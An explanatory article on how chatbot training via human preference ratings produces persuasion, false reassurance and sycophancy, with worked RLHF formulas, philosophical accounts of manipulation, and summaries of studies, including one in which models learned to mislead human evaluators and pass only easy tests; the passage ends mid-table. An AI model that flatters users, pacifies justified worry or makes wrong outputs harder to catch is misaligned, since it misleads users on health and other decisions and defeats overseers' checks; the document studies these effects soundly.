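# Persuasion and reassurance by AI systems: how models learn them and how they are measured

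## What persuasion is, and how a chatbot gets its manner of speaking

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people. A chatbot can persuade people, changing what they believe. It can also reassure them, making them comfortable with an answer whether or not it is right. Researchers study both effects, how training produces them, and how to measure them.

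Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. One reply advises throwing it out. It explains that the rice may well be harmless and nobody can tell by looking, but some bacteria survive cooking, grow at room temperature and leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Another reply cheerfully says that the rice is safe if heated until it steams all the way through, because this kills any bacteria, and tells the person to enjoy it.

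A person who knows little about food safety could easily prefer the second reply, which is smooth but wrong, to the first, which is hedged but accurate. The second gives the answer the person was hoping for and an instruction to follow, without admitting any doubt. Nothing on the screen marks it as false, and any stomach upset would come hours later. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between replies, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that these choices can give too much weight to a supportive or confident tone and too little to accuracy or proper uncertainty. He adds that longer answers can feel more thorough and even more trustworthy to someone who judges quickly.

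### The terms

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. A neighbour who campaigns door to door for a new playground is persuading. The word covers both fair and unfair means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adopt this usage as a middle course, since some scholars reserve the word for reasoned argument and others stretch it to include threats. They exclude coercion, which works by incentives too strong to refuse, whereas a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, use the word the same way because people and models instructed to change someone's mind are likely to mix fair and unfair means, and researchers need a word for the mixture.

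Rational persuasion is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. A dentist persuades rationally by showing a patient the cavity on an X-ray before recommending a filling. Because the definition concerns how a belief comes about, rational persuasion can still lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

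Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example through false urgency or guilt. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief, as when a seller turns back the mileage counter on a used car. Manipulation does not require deception. A relative who is refused a loan and responds by listing every past favour is manipulating even if everything they say is true, though philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be covert.

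Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen note that there may be no clear line between the two when someone uses true facts selectively.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A person does the same when they call a friend's doomed business plan brilliant. The term describes the speaker's behavior, whether or not it changes the listener's opinion. The praise may only strengthen the friend's existing belief in the plan.

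Words such as "meant to" are hard to apply to a machine, because scholars disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the issue by defining manipulative output through its likely effect. Such output is likely to convince, and it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Jones and Bergen look instead at where the behaviour comes from. A model's text may appear persuasive because its training text contained persuasion, because later training rewarded persuasion, or because the prompt called for it. This second approach lets researchers investigate each cause, but it requires some knowledge of how developers make a chatbot.

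### From text prediction to a chatbot

Training starts with a body of text that often contains hundreds of billions of words or more. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text but does not yet converse. In Lambert's example, such a model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany, because a list of quiz questions is a plausible continuation.

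The text contains plenty of persuasion, in advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches and letters from fraudsters, though nobody has rewarded the model for persuading at this point. Jones and Bergen note that a model could learn from such writing how people argue and appeal to emotion. It also absorbs more facts and counterarguments than any one person knows. The model can produce either of the rice replies, since the text includes both food-safety leaflets and breezy forum posts. The default depends largely on post-training, which is all training after the model has learned to predict text.

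Post-training usually begins with example dialogues, each made up of a user's message and a good reply. The model still learns by predicting text, but developers normally score only its predictions of the reply, so it doesn't learn to produce the user's message. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote the replies for about 13,000 training prompts.

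Whoever writes these replies sets the model's tone. If the examples open with sympathy, put the conclusion in the first line and rarely express doubt, the model will tend to write the same way, even on topics where the writers would have hesitated. Lambert reports that replies from stronger language models have largely replaced human ones at this stage, so a chatbot can pick up its manner from another chatbot.

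An example reply shows the model one way to answer, but not which of two answers is better, and for most open questions no formula can grade the answers. People find it far easier to choose between replies than to write a good one, so developers collect their choices. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Companies also collect such judgements from customers, who choose between side-by-side replies or click thumbs-up buttons.

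The chatbot learns its raters' tastes at this stage, and how developers collect the choices affects which tastes it picks up. A choice shows only which reply the rater preferred, and both may be wrong. Some rating forms record how strongly the rater prefers one reply, but developers commonly keep only which reply won. Lambert notes that it is unsettled who should judge the replies, since a rater who also wrote the prompt may encourage sycophancy. The instructions given to raters also affect the result. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

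Further training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second model to predict them. This reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. In its most common form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

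Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 70 of 100 raters preferred the cheerful reply about rice, the best fit would give that reply a lead of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The formula has no term for truth, so an accurate reply scores well only to the extent that raters recognised its accuracy and cared about it, or liked something else that tends to accompany accuracy.

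Optimisation comes last. The chatbot writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. The procedure as a whole is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, developers subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts away from the model that learned from example dialogues. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

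r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before optimisation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the chatbot at first gave the two replies to the rice question equally often. With β = 1, training would lead it to reproduce the raters' 70 to 30 split. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, the odds in favour of the cheerful reply would be about 69 to 1, so nearly 99 users in 100 would receive the reply that 70 raters in 100 preferred. These numbers are invented, and real training does not reach the exact solution, but in general, the weaker the penalty, the more the chatbot exaggerates a modest preference among raters. Whether training on approval also teaches models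 to mislead their raters has to be tested by experiment.

A reward model can predict how far a reply will shift a reader's opinion, rather than whether people will approve of it. The same optimisation then trains the chatbot directly for persuasion.

Training methods have multiplied since 2022. Some adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other language models now supply part of the comparisons, though the leading companies do not disclose how much. For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check, so the reward depends less on taste. Some developers also shape personality deliberately. Anthropic introduced "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024. The model generates questions about a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. Anthropic chose traits including curiosity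 and open-mindedness, but Lambert notes that the technique could instil any trait, good or bad.

Instructions in the prompt can change how a chatbot speaks without further training. A company that deploys a chatbot can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see them. If these instructions tell the model to win the user over to a cause, it uses whatever it has already learned about persuasion.

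### Choosing the best of several replies

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Best-of-k selection is a simpler way to use the same reward model, and it doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. The chatbot writes k replies to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Selection can greatly change what users see. Suppose the chatbot writes the cheerful rice reply one time in ten, and the reward model always scores it highest. Without selection, a user has a 10% chance of seeing it. With k = 8 candidates, the chance that at least one is cheerful, and is therefore chosen, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With k = 32, it is 97%.

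The method has two drawbacks. The chatbot must write k replies for every answer, and selection can only pick from what the chatbot would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can build up small changes over many rounds. The second limit is useful in experiments because, if the same chatbot behaves differently with selection switched on, the difference comes from the reward model's selections and not from a change in the chatbot. Developers who want to keep the effect can train the chatbot on the selected replies, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

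### What a study can measure

A study of a persuasive or reassuring chatbot may measure the text, the listener's belief or the listener's feelings about the exchange.

Researchers can measure persuasion in a chatbot's text by looking for features such as false claims, expressions of certainty or appeals to guilt. Either human readers or an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's replies, can do this. The method is cheap because it needs no listeners, but it identifies only attempts at persuasion, not whether they work.

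Measuring belief requires human participants, who give their opinion after the conversation and often before it as well. Researchers compare them with a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the two groups, in percentage points. The control group lets researchers separate the chatbot's influence from the changes that occur when people simply think about a question twice. Some studies also test behaviour, since a person may report a new opinion without acting on it.

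Feelings are a matter for questionnaires and ratings: whether the person found the chatbot helpful, trusted it, felt relieved or would use it again.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, combines all of these in one design. The researchers count manipulative cues in the model's messages and call their frequency propensity. Participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then face two requests to act on it, one involving money. Efficacy is the change relative to the control group. Participants also give their general impressions of the model in a closing survey. The control group reads information cards that also favour one side, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

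The three measurements can give different results for the same reply. A reader who checks the cheerful rice reply for accuracy will fail it. A belief measure will show if a person has become more confident that the rice is safe, but it would show the same rise if the rice really were safe, so a researcher has to establish the truth separately. The person may still give the reply an excellent satisfaction rating. That rating is the closest of the three to the data RLHF uses, because a rater's choice records which reply they liked, not what they came to believe or whether they ate the rice.

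## How informing a person differs from merely calming them

A man notices that a mole on his back has changed shape and asks a friend whether he should worry. Without looking at the mole, the friend tells him it will be nothing, because these things always are, and the man sleeps well. His belief is true if the mole is harmless, but if it is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the friend has given him false reassurance, which means telling or implying that there is no problem when there is one.

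Persuasion pacifies when it lowers doubt or worry without regard to whether they are justified. The friend's remark does this even if the mole is harmless. A doctor who examines the mole carefully but misreads it gives false reassurance, even though the doctor did consider whether the worry was justified. So whether a statement is true doesn't by itself settle whether the speaker was informing or pacifying. Philosophers have looked for the difference in how the speaker treats the listener's reasoning and in whether the speaker cares about the truth. Another approach is to check whether the listener's beliefs become more accurate.

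### Respect for the listener's reasoning

Most of the philosophical work concerns manipulation. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a norm, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists the norms: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Someone who is falsely calm about a melanoma falls short of at least two of them. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" also covers nagging and other pressure, which can work without creating any false belief, because it counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake.

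Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation instead as hidden influence. They use an example about martinis to show how this differs from Noggle's 1996 account. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. They create a desire the person has no good reason to act on, but they do it openly, so the person can weigh the temptation and make their own decision. Other friends, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person stays sober, which the person believes is the better choice. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated the person.

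Guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, since the target usually notices them and people still call them manipulation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses such cases to argue that manipulation is sometimes overt. The view is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A user who asks for reassurance knows that the reply may be reassuring. They probably don't know that earlier raters' preference for reassurance helped to produce the reply, but it is unclear whether this is hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, because they describe a manipulator steering someone towards the manipulator's own ends.

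The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues is based on a reply's likely effect on decision-making and requires neither a hidden motive nor an intention. They also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. A reply that weakens someone's reasoning causes process harm even if the person reaches the right answer.

### Indifference to truth

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, contrasts a liar with a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He is not trying to give them false beliefs about American history, and does not much care what they believe about it.

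Frankfurt refines the idea with an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who was recovering from having her tonsils out, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt reads him as objecting that she isn't trying to describe anything accurately, rather than accusing her of a lie or even a careless mistake. Someone can therefore speak without trying to be accurate and still happen to be right, as the friend may be about the mole.

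*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that developers have built this indifference into chatbots, because RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which requires an answer to be true. This goes too far, since raters often favour accuracy when they can recognise it. The argument is more convincing for questions that raters cannot check, which include many requests for reassurance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how far RLHF pushes models towards indifference, using two older open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

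A remaining difficulty is that a machine may not care about anything. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a way around this by treating manipulation as negligence, in which manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the listener. This negligence need not be a state of mind. According to Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a website's design can serve a function that no person or group intended. Similarly, one can ask whether training favoured a chatbot's style of reply because such replies showed people reasons or because people liked them. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training, but they can change the facts of a case and see whether the chatbot's verdict changes too.

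### Three hard cases

One could define informing someone as bringing their beliefs closer to the truth. This standard of accuracy matches the philosophical accounts in easy cases but differs from them in harder ones.

A road-safety campaign may use an emotional appeal to convey a true claim, for example by showing graphic pictures of what happens to drivers who text. The pictures may contain no new information, but it would be odd to call them manipulative. On Noggle's 1996 account, they are acceptable if the fear suits the danger. They are also acceptable on Susser and colleagues' account, because anyone can see the campaign's aim. El-Sayed and colleagues treat emotion as a proper part of rational thought, so on their account a frightening picture can be part of rational persuasion. By the standard of accuracy, the result depends on the viewer. The same picture moves a driver who thought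 the risk trivial closer to the truth, but moves one who already exaggerates the risk further from it.

Suppose a pharmacist recommends a supplement, goes through three published trials with the customer and answers every doubt, but the trials later turn out to be wrong. Neither Susser and colleagues nor Frankfurt would find fault, because the pharmacist appealed openly to the customer's judgement and tried to get the answer right. The customer still leaves with a false belief, so the conversation failed by the standard of accuracy. Noggle's approach could support either verdict, because philosophers who share it disagree about whether to judge a belief faulty by what the influencer believes or by the facts. If the pharmacist had also known of two other trials that found no benefit and left them out, the customer would have heard exactly the same argument.

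Suppose a man is too scared to sleep because of a mole that is in fact harmless. A nurse examines it, puts a hand on his shoulder and quietly tells him that it is an ordinary mole. The touch and the quiet voice are not evidence about the mole, so a rule against all non-rational influence would forbid them, which seems absurd. Noggle's 1996 account gives a better answer, since the man's fear was out of proportion and the nurse brought it closer to what his situation warranted. But a friend who reassured him without looking at the mole could have left him equally calm, with the same true belief. Unlike the nurse, the friend would have said the same thing about a dangerous mole.

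### A worked example

In this invented example, people who have noticed a change in a mole rate their worry at 60 out of 100, then describe the mole to a chatbot and read its reply. Half of the moles are harmless and half are dangerous. In reply A, the chatbot tells everyone that moles change with age, and worry drops to 30 in both groups. In reply B, the chatbot responds to the edges, colour and growth that each person describes. It explains to people with harmless moles why theirs looks ordinary, and their worry drops to 20. It tells the others that a doctor should see the mole this week, and their worry drops only to 55.

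| | Worry after, harmless mole | Worry after, dangerous mole | Average fall in worry | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reply B | 20 | 55 | 22.5 | 35 |

A study that measured only the average change would rank reply A higher, by 30 points to 22.5. But A has the same effect whether or not the mole is dangerous, so nobody learns anything from it about their own mole. Average belief change therefore cannot separate informing from pacifying. The ranking also depends on how many of the moles are harmless. If nine in ten were, B's average fall would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points, and B would rank above A even though neither reply had changed.

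One can also score accuracy directly by treating worry as the person's estimate of the chance that the mole is dangerous. A common score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 for a dangerous mole and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless moles, the starting score is (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.26. It rises to 0.29 after reply A and falls to 0.12 after reply B. People who read A are therefore calmer but slightly less accurate than before they asked.

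Most studies report the persuasive effect as an average of this kind. To find the gap between the groups, researchers need cases in which they know the truth, including some in which the worry is justified, but many persuasion studies use political questions that have no agreed answer. The gap also doesn't show how the chatbot persuaded people. A chatbot that terrified people who have dangerous moles and flattered everyone else could produce a larger gap than reply B. Somebody has to read the conversation to judge whether the chatbot respected their reasoning.

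### When the evidence fits the listener's guess

Reading the conversation may not be enough, though, if the chatbot argues from evidence and has selected it to agree with the user. Two papers from February 2026 analyse this situation with an idealised listener, a Bayesian reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Such a reasoner increases the weight on a hypothesis h in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence d:

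p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) compares an impartial source with an agreeable one. The impartial source passes on evidence as the world produces it. As this evidence accumulates, the reasoner comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts it, and if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the reasoner's confidence in it approaches 100%.

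The agreeable source waits for the user to state a guess, h*, and then supplies evidence of the kind one would expect if h* were true. The user does not know this and treats the evidence as coming from the world. Batista and Griffiths assume that the user states each hypothesis as often as their current confidence in it would suggest. They then average over the guesses a user might state and the evidence each guess might bring back. With d₀ for what the user knew at the start and d₁ for the new evidence, the result is

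average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, then, users' beliefs are the same after the exchange as before it, because evidence made to match their guesses appears in the proportions they already expected and so contains no new information about the world.

Invented numbers can illustrate the proof. Someone is 70% sure of a wrong idea and 30% sure of the right one, and evidence drawn from either idea supports that idea 60% of the time. One piece of evidence for the wrong idea raises the person's confidence in it from 70% to 78%, and one piece against it lowers that confidence to 61%. An impartial source draws from the right idea, so it gives evidence for the wrong one 40% of the time, and average confidence in the wrong idea falls to about 68%. The agreeable source draws from each idea in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so it gives evidence for the wrong idea 0.7 × 0.6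 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, and the average stays at exactly 70%.

Individual users, however, move away from 70%, growing more certain as they keep receiving evidence that fits what they said. In the long run, about 70 of 100 such users would become almost sure of the wrong idea and about 30 almost sure of the right one, and all of them would feel that they had looked into the matter.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat as the chatbot. They adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another set of numbers.

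Many people guess something narrower than the real rule, such as "increases by 2". If the chatbot then shows 8-10-12, the example is true, but it fits both the guess and the real rule. Someone who believes the chatbot picks its examples at random is right to grow more confident, because evenly spaced numbers would be a coincidence under the real rule. An example such as 2-8-14 would have exposed the error.

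The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions to confirm people's guesses, 8.4% found the rule and average confidence rose by 9.5 points. With no instructions about which examples to choose, GPT-5.1-Chat had much the same effect: 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot chose examples to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule and confidence fell by 20.6 points. A list of random even numbers worked best, with 29.5% finding the rule. Confidence in that group fell by 56.8 points, and much of the drop was justified because most of these people still had the wrong rule. In the fifth version, which had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

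The results on confidence are strong, while those on discovery are mixed. The difference in discovery rates between confirming examples (8.4%) and contradicting examples (14.1%) could be due to chance. The difference between the random list and the default chatbot is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. More people also dropped out with the random list, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% with the confirming chatbot. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, the random list would still have a higher discovery rate than the default chatbot. The puzzle was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond the same way about their health or politics.

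### When a rational listener is misled

The listener in that proof doesn't know that the source is agreeable. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether it would help to warn the listener, or to stop the chatbot from making things up. They simulated the conversations on a computer, with no human participants. A Bayesian user starts undecided between a true and a false claim, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one of the two, and the chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents a fact if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was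 sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

An impartial chatbot misled almost no one. The share of people misled was clearly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was, because the chatbot was then only repeating the user's first opinion back to them. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user thought, misled fewer people.

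Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but did not remove it. Under the model's settings, when the user voices the false claim, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. When the user voices the true claim, the chatbot reports a fact against it only if both facts oppose it, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. For an undecided user, the chance of hearing a fact that supports the false claim averages 40%, the same as with an impartial source, so the facts tend to lead towards the truth. But once a user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, most of the facts they hear will support it. An unlucky early run of true facts can be enough to push a user past that point.

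Warning the user also helped. Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not of how often it replies that way. The warned user was misled far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and the user stopped trusting the chatbot. Selected truths misled a warned user more effectively than inventions did, probably because they leave fewer signs of sycophancy. The researchers compare this with a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge understands the strategy.

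Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist being misled. That holds only within the model, where the user has no other source of information. A real person can ask a doctor, or ask the chatbot to argue the opposite case. The simulations therefore don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in practice. They do show that it can happen without false statements, poor reasoning or a chatbot that aims to persuade. The simulated chatbot only validates what the user has just said. Each reply would prove accurate and well supported if checked on its own, so a reader could find the fault only by looking at what the replies leave out as a whole.

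### The value of comfort

Holding every soothing reply to a standard of accuracy may seem harsh, since comfort is worth having for its own sake and a person who has calmed down may also think better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means is manipulation, but that human relations depend so heavily on such kindnesses that manipulation is not typically bad.

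Empathy and the verdict are separate parts of a reply. A chatbot can tell the man with the mole that his fear is understandable and that he was right to ask, and then tell him that a doctor should see it this week. The first part can be the same for everyone, because it is true whatever the mole turns out to be, but the second has to change with the facts. Reply A did harm because it gave everyone the same verdict, not because it was kind to everyone.

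In practice, informing and calming are harder to separate. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to agree to it when they hear the first. Some framing is unavoidable, but that does not excuse a surgeon who chooses the frame to get consent. A gentle tone may also imply that nothing is wrong, regardless of the words. The rule-discovery experiment is weak evidence about the effect of tone. Slightly more people found the rule with the enthusiastic chatbot than with the default one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The enthusiastic chatbot was also free to choose its own examples, so tone and evidence varied together. Trials of agreeable chatbots come closer to testing how manner affects people's judgement.

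Sometimes the answer itself is what comforts a person. A widow who asks whether her husband suffered may have no decision that depends on the answer, and many people would forgive a kind reply that went beyond the evidence. A man who asks whether his mole is dangerous is in a different position, because he has to decide whether to see a doctor.

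## Training on human approval: what models learn to do

Suppose raters see many pairs of equally accurate replies, one confident and one hedged, and choose the confident one 60% of the time. Although this preference is mild, a chatbot trained on these choices may hardly ever hedge.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference gives the confident reply a lead in reward of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model π₀, the exact optimum of training is

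π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Both replies share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one divides the probability of the confident reply by that of the hedged one:

odds after training = odds before × e^(0.405/β) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β)

The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are therefore raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 the power is 10, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. A chatbot that initially gave the confident reply half the time ends up giving it about 98% of the time.

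| Penalty weight β | Odds multiply by | Confident replies, starting from 50% | Confident replies, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

Training rewards a high average score, not a match to the raters' 60–40 split. The confident reply always scores higher, so only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the model giving any hedged replies. The result also depends on how often the starting model gave the confident reply. If it did so 0.01% of the time, the same training would raise that to only about 0.6%.

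The example assumed that the replies were equally accurate, but raters' preference for confidence can also outweigh their preference for accuracy. Suppose that when two replies sound equally sure, raters choose the accurate one 55% of the time, because they can rarely tell which it is, and that the two preferences add up. Accuracy then adds ln(55/45), or about 0.2, to a reply's score, half as much as confidence does. A confident wrong reply therefore scores about 0.2 higher than a hedged right one, and at β = 0.1 an even split between them becomes 89% to 11% in favour of the wrong one.

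Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same optimum and list what it leaves out about real training. The optimum assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that the optimiser reaches the exact solution. In practice, both work with limited data, capacity and computing power, so a real chatbot may stop well short of 98%. It may also produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike, which the formula doesn't cover. Replies differ in many ways besides confidence, and all of them affect the score at once.

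Best-of-k selection also amplifies raters' preferences, without any of the approximations in reinforcement learning. It picks the highest-scoring candidate, however small its lead. If a chatbot generated confident replies half the time and every confident reply scored slightly above every hedged one, choosing the best of eight candidates would show users a confident reply 1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6% of the time, whether raters preferred confidence by 60% to 40% or by 51% to 49%. In reality, the scores of confident and hedged replies overlap, which weakens the effect.

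### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. Each reply to such a message either agrees with the user or does not. Let p be the share of agreeing replies before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies and the others. The change in the share of agreeing replies is then exactly

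p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The formula can be checked against the confidence example. With p = 0.5, m₁ = 58, m₀ = 1 and Z = 29, it gives a rise of about 48 points, from 50% to 98%.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, so a model that reliably gives the correct answer has some protection against becoming sycophantic. The averages m₁ and m₀ depend heavily on the few replies with the highest scores, because the exponential magnifies them. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies score worse on average.

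When the penalty is strong and training changes the chatbot only a little, the direction of that change depends on the average rewards, which reflect how strongly raters prefer each reply as well as how often. For example, an agreeing reply might beat nine out of ten corrections by 60% to 40% but lose to the tenth, an unusually clear one, by 99% to 1%. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are then 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, which is slightly negative. Light training would therefore make the chatbot correct people more often, even though raters choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons.

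Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five leading assistants it tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues note that this link remained after the paper's analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities of the replies. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

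Raters might prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake for two reasons. They may find agreement kinder or more supportive, or they may share the mistake and think the reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason would matter most when the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies, but they have not tested this.

Researchers tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. The prompts were factual questions in which the user either gave a wrong hint or challenged a first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 replies, half with instructions to endorse the user's mistake and half with instructions to correct it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The correcting replies scored higher on the rest, so these reward models do not generally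 score agreement above correction.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and had a different chatbot answer them with best-of-k selection. As k grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the explanation quite directly, because selection leaves the chatbot unchanged. The test is still somewhat artificial, since the chatbot that produced the scored replies was instructed to agree or disagree. The researchers also found that a chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

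### Training towards what evaluators accept

A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with people, but when it can't find the right answer, it could also learn to make a wrong one harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. Other researchers have since found serious problems with the experiment.

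In the reading task, Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, and argue for its choice. The researchers trained the model in separate runs with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to difficult problems. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

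People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues compared their verdicts with the known correct answers on 250 questions per task.

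Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last column below includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
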